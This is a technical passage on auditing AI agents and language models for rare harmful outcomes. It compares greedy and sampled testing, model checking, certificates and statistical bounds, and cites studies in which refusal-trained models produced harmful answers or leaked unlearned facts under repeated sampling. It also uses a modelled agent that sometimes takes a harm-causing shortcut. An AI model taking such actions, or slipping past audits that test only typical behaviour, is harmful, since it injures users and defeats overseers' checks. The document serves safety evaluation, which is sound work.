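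The greedy run also may not be the agent's most probable run, because the most probable first action can lead to a point where the probability is spread over many next actions. Suppose the agent takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it chooses among ten equally probable actions, and after B, only one action is possible. The greedy run has a probability of 0.06, while the run through B has a probability of 0.4. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy and sampled chains of reasoning on school mathematics and commonsense questions, and reports that the greedy chain was often less probable than the most probable sampled one.

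### Adding up more paths

An auditor who can compute the probability of a run can examine several of the most probable runs instead of one. In a deterministic environment, this gives a bound on each side:

(total probability of the bad runs found) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (total probability of the clean runs found).

Consider an agent that chooses between two actions at each step, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Over 10 steps, one run always takes the more likely action (the greedy choice), and 10 runs depart from it once. If the greedy run is clean, the probability of a bad outcome is at most 40%. If the other 10 runs are also clean, this upper bound falls to 8.6%, and if the 45 runs with two departures are clean too, it falls to about 1.2%. But over 200 steps, a typical run has ten departures, and covering 99% of the probability would take more than 10^24 runs.

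The method works very well for the two-action agent, because shortcuts are rare and its runs are short. An auditor with a model of the environment can group the runs by how many shortcuts they contain. By working out only what happens in runs with at most one shortcut, and treating every run with a second shortcut as harmful, the auditor can show that p lies between 0.495% and 0.501%.

A method for detecting memorised text makes the same idea practical for language models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of a text and tested whether it would continue with the next 50. The probability of one exact continuation is easy to compute, since a single pass of the model over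 the text gives the probability of every token. But a copy with a changed comma should also count, so they accepted any continuation within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. Even allowing only two substitutions would give more than a trillion such continuations.

Beam search looks for the probable ones among them. It keeps a limited number of unfinished continuations, the *beam*, and extends them all by one token at a time:

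1. For each of the 20 continuations in the beam, the search considers the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It multiplies the probability of the continuation by the probability of each of these tokens, which gives up to 800 longer continuations.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable and discards the others.
4. After the last token, it keeps all 800, selects those that are close enough to the original, and adds up their probabilities.

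The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model reproduces the passage, because the search computes each continuation's probability exactly and counts none twice. The bound applies to a model that samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, and the probabilities would differ under another sampling rule.

Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so a greedy test for exact copying would have found nothing. Yet the exact passage had a probability of 0.143, and together with the close variants that the search found, the total was 0.716. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 continuations, whereas reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 by sampling would take around 100,000 samples.

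The gap also appears across many texts. Cooper and colleagues took 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B. Greedy testing found exact copies for 0.61% of them and close copies for 1.62%. With beam search, 2.57% had at least a 0.001 probability of being generated as a close copy. For articles written after the model's training, the rates were near zero, so the method does not seem to misclassify ordinary prose as memorised.

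The search succeeds because memorised text is unusually probable. If a 50-token continuation has a total probability of 0.001, the geometric mean probability of its tokens is about 0.87. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most 0.5, so the continuation can include at most 9 such tokens. It therefore stays near the top of the ranking at almost every step, and the search is likely to keep it. If a harmful outcome could instead come about in a million ways, each very improbable, the search might discard all of them and return a lower bound of 0, which is correct but uninformative.

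Cooper and colleagues also compute an upper bound. Whenever the search discards an unfinished continuation that could still end close to the original, they record its probability. They then add these probabilities to the lower bound, as if all of these continuations had led to a copy. They say this upper bound is often loose and don't use it in their estimates. In an audit, beam search can therefore prove that an agent is too dangerous much more easily than it can prove that an agent is safe.

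### How far greedy and sampled results differ

The bounds allow a large gap between the two policies but don't show how large it is in practice. For a small enough environment, the auditor can compute both probabilities exactly, as Gross and Spieker did for their wall-climbing game (Crazy Climber) and their dodging game (Avoidance). In a third game, Freeway, they computed the probability that a chicken gets across a busy road.

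| Game | Result, greedy | Result, sampled | States, greedy → sampled | Transitions, greedy → sampled | Seconds, greedy → sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (reaches the goal) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 → 496 | 340 → 2,000 | 2.5 → 11 |
| Crazy Climber (collision) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 → 40,960 | 32,768 → 270,336 | 146 → 1,313 |
| Avoidance (collision within the step limit) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 → 15,625 | 8,698 → 892,165 | 1.5 → 1,325 |

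The sampled and greedy policies agree in Freeway and Avoidance. In Crazy Climber, the sampled policy almost certainly departs from the greedy path at some point, so the bound on p is 1, and p is also 1.

The greedy check is appealing because it takes much less computation. In Avoidance, the sampled policy can reach 25 times as many states as the greedy one, and checking it took almost 900 times as long. Most of that time was probably spent querying the neural network in each state, because building and checking the whole environment without any policy took only 2 seconds. But an auditor can't know in advance whether a game is like Avoidance or like Crazy Climber. Gross and Spieker could tell only because they had also checked the sampled policy.

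For language models, researchers have to compare the greedy answer with many sampled ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. One request was for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers did not disguise the requests or use any other trick to get around the refusals. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Another model then judged how harmful each answer was.

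| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the greedy test found one request with a harmful answer, and sampling found 56. The greedy test also found no difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although sampling found a gap of ten percentage points. Angell and colleagues report that the order of these two models changes after 1,000 samples per request, so a buyer who chose between them on greedy results could pick the one that can give harmful answers to more requests.

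The right-hand column does not give the probability of a harmful answer. If a request draws one with a probability of one in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of appearing in that column. The judge's mistakes also matter much more with so many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as harmful for a perfectly safe model. The large differences between the models suggest that such errors do not explain the whole effect, since the same judge scored all five, but they could account for part of it. (The researchers go on to estimate the per-request probabilities with far fewer samples, using a technique called importance sampling.)

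### The evidence from unlearning

Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, provides similar comparisons. The bad outcome is an answer that reveals the knowledge. In an early study, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove everything about Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the removal had worked. But when they sampled many answers and computed a statistical upper bound on the probability of a leak, the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true probabilities may be lower than these bounds.

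Their results on a second dataset were more favourable to greedy testing. For two of the unlearning methods, the sampled answers contained, on average, as much information as the greedy answer. But some sampled answers revealed far more than the average. A greedy test can therefore be accurate about an agent's typical behaviour and still miss its worst behaviour.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks accumulate over repeated answers. Their measure, also called leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If the judge only decides between "leak" and "no leak", and p is the probability that a single answer to a question leaks, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k for each question, averaged over the questions. They used facts about invented authors to compare the unlearned models with one that had never seen the facts. The table shows some of their results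 for a small Llama model at temperature 1.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO (existing method) | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (existing method) | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK (existing method) | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

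All the existing methods leak much more over 128 answers than over one. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't make models forget. But the retrained model, which has nothing to forget, scores 0.622, which must come from guessing or from a judge that is too generous. In another of their tests, the question is which new bus route replaces route 666, and the answer is 669. A model retrained without the relevant news articles also produced "669" at least once in 64 attempts. Over 128 answers, BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model, so their scores are not clear evidence of remaining knowledge. NPO scores above it, which is better evidence.

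The study suggests why one improbable token can be enough for a leak. When an unlearned model samples the first token of the sensitive answer, it often gives the following tokens a high probability. The greedy policy never selects that first token, so it never reaches the later ones. An agent could go wrong in the same way if one unusual command leads to a state where harmful commands are the most probable.

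Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same as k grew and agreed with the greedy ranking, which supports using greedy tests for rough comparisons. However, their table shows that LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO in a single answer but more over 128 answers.

### An index of hidden risk

Joshi and colleagues propose a single number for the risk that greedy testing misses, the *deterministic illusion index*. It compares two quantities over a set of harmful prompts: R_greedy, the share with a harmful greedy answer, and R_k, the share with at least one harmful answer among k samples. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

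(R_k − R_greedy) / R_k.

For k = 8, the index is 0.20 for Phi-2, an older and smaller model, and 0.89 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The paper concludes that more capable models look safest in greedy tests and have the most risk that those tests miss. It describes these figures as simulation results, so they are weaker evidence than the counts by Angell and colleagues.

The index can also mislead. The two shares are 3% and 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and 30% and 55% for Mistral-7B. The gap is 25 percentage points for both models, but the index divides it by a smaller total for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, giving 0.89 compared with 0.45 for Mistral-7B. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the safer model on both shares. The two-action agent shows a more basic problem. Its greedy policy never causes harm, so its index would be practically 1 even if p were one in a million. An auditor who needs a bound should report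 R_k or p itself.

The index also mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of having eight chances to fail, because it compares one greedy answer with eight sampled ones. To separate the two effects, the auditor would have to compare the greedy answer with a single sampled answer and then compute the effect of repetition.

### When a greedy audit is enough

If the operator runs the agent greedily, the greedy policy is the deployed policy and the right one to test. In a deterministic environment, one run establishes what the agent will do on that exact task, but not on a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A greedy agent's history also changes whenever a tool returns a different result, and each history needs its own test.

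A greedy audit is also enough if the auditor can show that the sampled policy rarely departs from the greedy one. Some sampling settings make departures rare. *Top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a limit. If the limit is 0.2, the most probable token is the only candidate whenever its probability is above 0.2, so the policy is almost greedy. In the tests on fictional authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that drawing more answers hardly increased leaks at this setting, even at temperature 1. With a limit of 1, which removes no tokens, drawing more answers increased leaks even at temperature 0.2. An auditor therefore needs to know all the sampling settings, and the audit no longer applies if the operator changes them.

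Greedy deployment may not be fully deterministic in practice, because rounding differences can change the answer even at temperature 0, as the Thinking Machines engineers showed in September 2025. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. An agent at temperature 0 is therefore still a mixture of deterministic policies, but these policies differ only where two tokens are nearly tied.

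An auditor with access to the token probabilities can record the margin between the two most probable tokens at each step. Rounding is unlikely to change a run in which every margin is large. Where two tokens nearly tie, the auditor can force the other token and test the resulting run too. This takes one extra run per near tie, plus more if the new runs contain near ties.

The operator can also remove the variation by rewriting the code as the Thinking Machines engineers did, though Joshi and colleagues note that this slows the system down. The engineers treat the variation as a bug to fix, while Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical outputs the default goal, because a single fixed answer hides the model's other likely behaviour. Identical outputs are useful for a greedy audit because they make the tested policy and the deployed policy the same, but the outputs stay identical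 only while the system is unchanged. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, and that different hardware or a new software version can also alter the results.

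## Computing a bound from a model of the agent and its environment

A test covers only the runs that a policy happens to produce, or the few most probable ones. An auditor who has a model of the environment can instead use *probabilistic model checking* to compute p, the probability of the bad outcome, over all possible runs. The method gives the exact value of p, or a sound upper bound on it, for the policy and environment in the model. If the model is inaccurate, the result may not hold for the real system. Researchers have applied the method to a few small language models.

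### From a requirement to a probability

The calculation has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses the variables that describe a state and marks the states in which the bad outcome has occurred. The two-action agent needs one variable with three values, and the auditor marks the value "harmed".
2. The auditor writes the requirement in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a formal language for statements about how probable an event is during a run. The letter F stands for "eventually". P≤0.01 [F harmed] requires that harm occurs with probability at most 0.01, and P=? [F harmed] asks for the probability itself.
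3. A program builds the induced Markov chain outwards from the starting state. In each new state it queries the policy and adds the states that the chosen actions can lead to, until no new states appear.
4. The program weights the environment's probabilities by the policy's to get one probability for each transition.
5. A model checker, such as the programs Storm and PRISM, solves one equation for each state.

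Building the chain outwards saves a lot of work if the policy is deterministic, because the program doesn't have to process states that the policy never reaches. It saves little for an LLM's sampled policy, which usually gives every action a nonzero probability.

For the two-action agent, let x be the probability of eventual harm from the working state. A step that changes nothing leaves the agent still facing the probability x, and a finished task adds no harm. This gives

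x = 0.999 × 0.9x + 0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5x).

The right-hand side simplifies to 0.8996x + 0.0005, so 0.1004x = 0.0005 and x is about 0.00498. This is the p of about 0.5% used so far.

With thousands of states, model checkers often solve the equations by repetition. They set every unknown probability to 0, compute the right-hand sides, put the results back in and continue. For the two-action agent, the values are 0.0005, then 0.00095, and so on up towards 0.00498. They approach the answer from below, so a program that stops early reports too small a risk. An auditor who needs a sound upper bound can start from 1 instead. The value is then about 0.125 after 20 rounds and 0.0051 after 88, and it never falls below the true probability. (The program first has to find the states from which harm is unreachable and set them to 0. The equation for "finished" is just x = x, which any number satisfies.)

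### Which claim each number supports

The worst-case probability comes from the same equation with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

x = max(0.9x, 0.5 + 0.5x).

The only solution is x = 1. In PRISM and Storm, the auditor asks for Pmax instead of P and provides the MDP without a policy.

| Query | Model | Answer | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| P=? [F harmed] | Chain of the greedy policy | 0 | The agent never causes the harm if it always takes its most probable action |
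| P=? [F≤7 harmed] | Chain of the sampled policy | 0.26% | Harm within the first seven steps of a run |
| P=? [F harmed] | Chain of the sampled policy | 0.498% | Harm in a run of any length, under this policy |
| Pmax=? [F harmed] | MDP without a policy | 1 | Harm under any policy that uses these two actions |

All four answers are exact, so a reader cannot tell from a result's precision which claim it supports. The greedy and sampled answers can be as far apart as 0 and 1, as they were in Crazy Climber. Limiting the number of steps can also change the answer. The seven-step figure is about half of p because many of the two-action agent's runs last longer than seven steps.

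The answers are also exact only for the numbers in the model. If the true probability of the shortcut were 0.002 instead of 0.001, p would be 0.99%. The worst-case answer would still be 1 because it doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities.

### Certificates

An auditor can also bound p without solving the equations. A *certificate* is a function V that gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

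- V is at least 1 in every state where the bad outcome has occurred.
- V is never negative.
- From every other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If all three hold, p is at most the value of V in the starting state. The average of V over many runs begins at that value and can never rise. V is at least 1 in every run that has ended in harm and never below 0 in the others, so the average is at least the fraction of runs that have ended in harm. That fraction therefore can't exceed the starting value of V. If V starts at 0.005, for example, at most 0.5% of runs can end in harm.

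For the two-action agent, try V = 0.005 for "working", 0 for "finished" and 1 for "harmed". After one step from "working", the average is

0.8996 × 0.005 + 0.0999 × 0 + 0.0005 × 1 = 0.004998.

This is just below 0.005, so the certificate is valid and proves that p is at most 0.5%. A starting value of 0.004 fails because the average after one step would be about 0.0041. A certificate for the worst case must satisfy the third condition for each action separately. For the shortcut, this means V ≥ 0.5 + 0.5V, so V must be at least 1.

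Certificates suit audits because checking one is easier than finding one. A developer could supply V, and the auditor would only need to check the three conditions, without trusting the program that found it.

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves that if the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most some limit, even over a run of unlimited length, then a certificate for that limit exists. The proof uses the function that gives each state its true probability of harm, which satisfies all three conditions. But computing that function is the original problem, so in practice people search among simpler functions, such as polynomials, and may find none that proves the limit they need.

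Many methods allow V to rise on average by up to a small amount β per step. The probability of harm within H steps is then at most V(start) + βH. For the two-action agent, the simplest choice is V = 1 for "harmed" and 0 elsewhere, which gives β = 0.0005. Over seven steps the bound is 0.35%, not far above the true 0.26%. But the bound grows by the same amount each step and reaches 100% after 2,000 steps, even though the true probability never exceeds 0.5%.

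Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several certificates on a point that moves along a line by a small random amount at each step. The point starts near the middle of the safe stretch, and the true probability that it leaves within ten steps is 1.2%. A certificate built from a polynomial of degree 4 gave an upper bound of 17.3%. Raising the degree to 12 lowered the bound to 16.1%, and raising it to 16 brought no further improvement. They also divided the line into cells and computed a bound for the resulting finite model. The bound was 24.9% with cells of width 0.1, which is worse than the polynomial bounds, but 2.5% with cells of width 0.02. They prove that the bound from the cells approaches the true value as the cells shrink, while certificates that use β have no such guarantee.

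### Grouping states with intervals

Dividing a continuous range into cells is an example of *abstraction*, which replaces a large model with a smaller one by treating many states as one. A neural network may assign an action different probabilities in two states that are grouped together, so an *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The solver uses the most dangerous values within these ranges.

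Suppose the auditor of the two-action agent knows only that the probability of the shortcut lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. The most dangerous value in that range, 0.002, gives a sound upper bound of 0.99% on p. If the range were 0 to 1, the bound would be 100%, the same as the worst-case probability. Narrower ranges bring the bound closer to the true p.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses this idea to check neural networks that choose their actions at random. Such a network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. For each group of states, an optimisation program finds the highest and lowest score that each action can receive, and these limits give a range for the action's probability. If the range is too wide, the method splits the group in two and tries again. To decide where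 to split, it samples 1,000 states from the group and looks for the boundary that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Bacci and Parker prove that the probability of failure in the finished abstraction is never lower than in the original system.

The settings make a large difference. In one of Bacci and Parker's tests, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy can only speed up or slow down the following car, and the bad outcome is that this car overtakes the position of the car ahead within seven steps. The table shows four of the bounds they computed for this problem.

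| Shape of the groups | Widest range allowed | New groups merged into earlier ones? | Groups in the model | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

All four bounds are sound, so the true probability is at most 0.031. An auditor who stopped at the first setting would have reported 0.62, which is high mainly because of the abstraction rather than the car. A high upper bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous, and an auditor who wants such evidence needs a lower bound.

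These networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and the method could typically check no more than seven steps within three hours. The environment was also deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policy.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the limit on the number of steps. In their models, the environment responds partly by chance and partly in ways that have no assigned probability. The method assumes that an adversary chooses the latter responses, which would suit an agent that reads web pages written by strangers. In the two-action example, suppose a stranger can set up the server so that the shortcut causes harm with any probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The method would assume 0.8, and the bound would be 0.79%.

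The method groups states by whether they satisfy simple conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1. It begins with a single condition that separates unsafe states from the rest, and computes the highest probability of harm in this crude model. If the result exceeds the auditor's limit, the method checks whether the real policy could follow the paths responsible. If it could not, the method adds conditions that rule those paths out and computes the probability again. The method produces both a lower and an upper bound.

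Vinzent and colleagues tried the method on 32 problems involving stacking blocks, sliding tiles and loading a truck, with 12 hours for each. It finished 16, proving for 10 of them that harm could occur with a probability of at least 0.95. For the other six, it produced upper bounds between 0.19 and 0.41. For 10 of the unfinished problems, the range for the probability of harm was still 0.1 to 1 when the program stopped. General-purpose model checkers, including Storm and PRISM, solved only one of the 32 problems. The method requires a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, so it could check an agent's greedy policy but not its sampled one.

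### Results for language models

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with an LLM. Gross and colleagues treated the LLM as a black box, so they did not have to analyse its internals. Their program follows the procedure above and queries the LLM for an action in each new state. The method therefore works for an LLM of any size, but it needs one query for every reachable state.

They tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. A walker on a frozen lake of 16 squares has to reach a frisbee without falling into any of four holes. A trader has to increase its capital without going bankrupt. For comparison, they trained an agent for each task by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The table shows the probability of the bad outcome.

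| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained agent | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's policy for the frozen lake probably never reaches the frisbee, even though its 0 looks like the best result in the table. The policy reaches only 4 states, with 10 transitions between them, exactly as it would if the model always answered "up". The walker would then slide back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes. The proof is correct, but the requirement was too weak, as it was for the robot that never leaves its starting square.

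The taxi results show less than the others because every LLM policy produced as many transitions as states, so each state had only one successor. A single run that continued until the taxi ran out of fuel or a state repeated would have given the same answer. Model checking adds more on the slippery frozen lake, where a single run could easily miss a fall.

Because Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds, they checked only one of the many deterministic policies that each LLM could follow. If an auditor checked the two-action agent this way, the agent would behave as it does with stored answers. The result would be 0 for 999 out of 1,000 seeds and 1 for the remaining seed, never 0.498%.

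The prompts also contained only the current state, whereas most agents see a record of everything they have done so far. Gross and colleagues present the work as showing that the method is feasible, and they did not try to find the best prompts. The models were small even when the study appeared in 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence about how safe LLMs are in general.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that the field has not moved far beyond this. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools for checking trained policies. Most check one decision at a time, for example whether a robot could choose to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Only three check more than one step, which matters because a policy can pass the check at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate. Only one tool covers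 transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. It checks single steps, and Marzari and colleagues do not consider it ready to use on trained policies.

Dantas and colleagues classified only one of the 38 studies of LLM agents they reviewed as using probabilistic methods, though a repeat of their search found ten eligible studies they had missed, including one that uses probabilistic model checking. The systems that had been verified handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software engineering task can take hundreds. Yes-or-no checks of a fixed workflow can handle many more steps. AgentProof, for example, checks the graph of steps around the LLM in less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Of the 18 workflows tested with it, 55% failed a policy on human approval. But such a tool cannot check a plan that the agent invents while it is running.

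### How the calculation fails

The most visible failure occurs when the model has too many states. The program then runs out of time or memory, or returns an upper bound close to 1. Dividing each variable into 100 cells gives 100 states for one variable, but a trillion for six. Querying the policy takes additional time if it is an LLM. Llama 3.2 needed 678 seconds for the 691 states of the trading task, or about one second per state, so a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, so a million states would take 28 years at that rate.

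Memory causes a failure that is harder to notice. The calculation assumes that the policy depends only on the state, but an LLM's choices depend on its whole context window. Suppose that after ten steps without success, the two-action agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. This raises its p to about 12.7%. An auditor who queried the agent only with a fresh prompt would find the probability 0.001, build the usual chain and report a p of 0.498%, without seeing any sign of the error.

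The auditor can look for this failure in records of complete runs. If the agent acts differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier, the state leaves out information that affects the agent's choices. Adding the number of failed attempts to the state would fix this example but would require more states. The auditor could also keep the single state and use an interval from 0.001 to 0.1 for the shortcut. The bound is then 35.7%, which is sound but almost three times the true value. For real agents, even finding the right interval is hard. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar problem for networks with an internal memory. Existing methods either leave the memory out or include memories that no actual run could produce, which makes their bounds too high.

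To check a sampled policy, the auditor also needs the probability of each action. Ollama, the program that Gross and colleagues used to run their models, did not provide token probabilities, which is one reason they fixed the seeds. An auditor could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but 1,000 answers from the two-action agent would include no shortcut 37% of the time. In that case, the auditor would enter 0 as the probability of the shortcut, and the model checker would return a probability of exactly 0 for the harm.

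Even with token probabilities, an auditor has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that the parser would accept as an action to get that action's probability. An auditor who can add up only some of them should assume that the remaining probability could belong to the dangerous action. Suppose the texts found so far total 0.995 for proceeding and 0.0005 for the shortcut. The remaining 0.0045 could all belong to the shortcut, so the shortcut's probability lies between 0.0005 and 0.005, and the sound upper bound on p is 2.5%.

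The most serious failure is a model of the environment that omits the route to the bad outcome. Suppose a bug in the repair script wipes the disk in one in 10,000 careful attempts, and the auditor doesn't know about it. The true p of the sampled policy is then 0.60% instead of 0.50%, a small change. But the greedy policy causes harm in about 0.1% of its runs, although the auditor has a proof that it never does. A finer abstraction or a longer calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the calculation is correct for the model.

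Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the auditor knows the environment's behaviour or has a good approximation of it. This is a very strong assumption for an agent with access to the internet or a command line. Using an LLM to write the model does not remove the assumption. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 translated plans into formal models that were nearly always well formed, but nobody had verified that the models captured the plans' meaning.

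The auditor can test a model of the environment by replaying recorded runs through it. If a run contains a transition that the model gives a probability of 0, the model is incomplete, and any proof based on it has to be redone. This test can miss rare transitions. With the faulty repair script, an average greedy run makes about ten attempts, so the auditor would need around 1,000 recorded runs to expect to see the bug once. Models learned from an agent's logs can miss rare transitions too, since they contain only recorded ones.

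## Bounding the outcome by sampling complete runs

An auditor who has no reliable model of the environment can run the whole agent many times and count the bad outcomes. This works for an agent of any size. But an unlucky sample can give a wrong bound, so the auditor has to state how probable such a sample is.

### The procedure

The calculation is valid only if the auditor settles four things before the first run:

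1. The bad outcome, how the judge will recognise it, and how to count a run that breaks off early.
2. The task distribution, which is the collection of tasks that the operator expects to give the agent, with their frequencies.
3. The sampling settings, including the model version, prompt, temperature, tools and safeguards.
4. The number of runs, the number of bad runs that the audit will tolerate, and the confidence level.

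The auditor then draws tasks at random from the distribution, runs the agent on them, has the judge label every run, and computes the bound.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that n independent runs all end without the bad outcome, which has probability (1 − p)^n. To get a bound, the auditor finds the p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

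An agent with p above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is 3.0% after 100 clean runs, and getting it below 1% takes at least 299.

This is weaker than the sound upper bounds that model checking gives. "95% confidence" means that an auditor who always works this way will state a bound that is too low in at most 5% of audits. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs. Showing that p is below 1% takes 459 clean runs at 99% confidence and 688 at 99.9%. Lowering the limit on p tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

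The test also often fails agents that are only moderately safer than the limit. The two-action agent has a p of 0.498%, half the limit, but it completes 299 runs without harm only 22% of the time. An agent needs a p of about 0.017% to pass 95% of the time.

### Allowing some bad runs

A plan that tolerates a few bad runs is fairer to such agents. If k of n runs are bad, the exact upper bound is the p at which k or fewer bad runs would have a 5% chance:

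sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For k = 0 this is the formula for a clean test, and for larger k a computer solves it. All the plans below show at 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

| Bad runs allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the two-action agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
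| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 58% |

To get both a lower and an upper bound, the auditor uses 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval.

How an auditor counts interrupted runs can greatly affect the result of a small test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated network attack in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. At 95% confidence, the success rate is at least 76% if the interrupted run is left out and at least 66% if it is counted as a failure. When an auditor is counting harmful outcomes, the cautious choice is to count an interrupted run as harmful.

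### From one run to a whole deployment

An operator who plans 10,000 independent runs may want the chance of any failure to stay below 1%. If each run fails with probability p, this requires 1 − (1 − p)^10,000 ≤ 0.01, so p can be at most about one in a million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 million test runs without a failure, or roughly 300 for every planned run. The ratio stays the same for larger deployments, so a test smaller than the deployment cannot show that the total risk is below 1% at this confidence level.

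Mathur gives a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model in that simulation. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. Auditors who need limits this low have to use methods that provide more information per run.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Auditors often run a small set of tasks several times each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, running each task five times. One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, so each model had 130 runs on τ-bench.

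If all 130 runs were free of some harm, the formula for independent runs would give a bound of 2.3%. But suppose an agent always causes the harm on 5% of the operator's tasks and never on the others. A random set of 26 tasks would include none of the harmful ones 26% of the time, so all the runs would be clean. If the runs were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing the harm, all 130 would be clean only about 0.1% of the time.

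The auditor can correct for this by counting tasks and treating a task as bad if any of its runs was bad. The 26 clean tasks then give a bound of 10.9%. This also bounds the average p over all tasks, because a task is at least as likely to produce harm in five runs as in one. Running 299 different tasks once each is more efficient and brings the bound below 1%. If the operator also draws a fresh task for every run, the auditor can use this average p in the formula for N runs. The average was misleading in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments because they made several attempts at the same tasks.

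Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much an agent varies on one task. Two common measures are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k.

With s = 0.9 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%. If an auditor of harm counts a clean run as a success, pass^k is the probability that all k runs stay clean.

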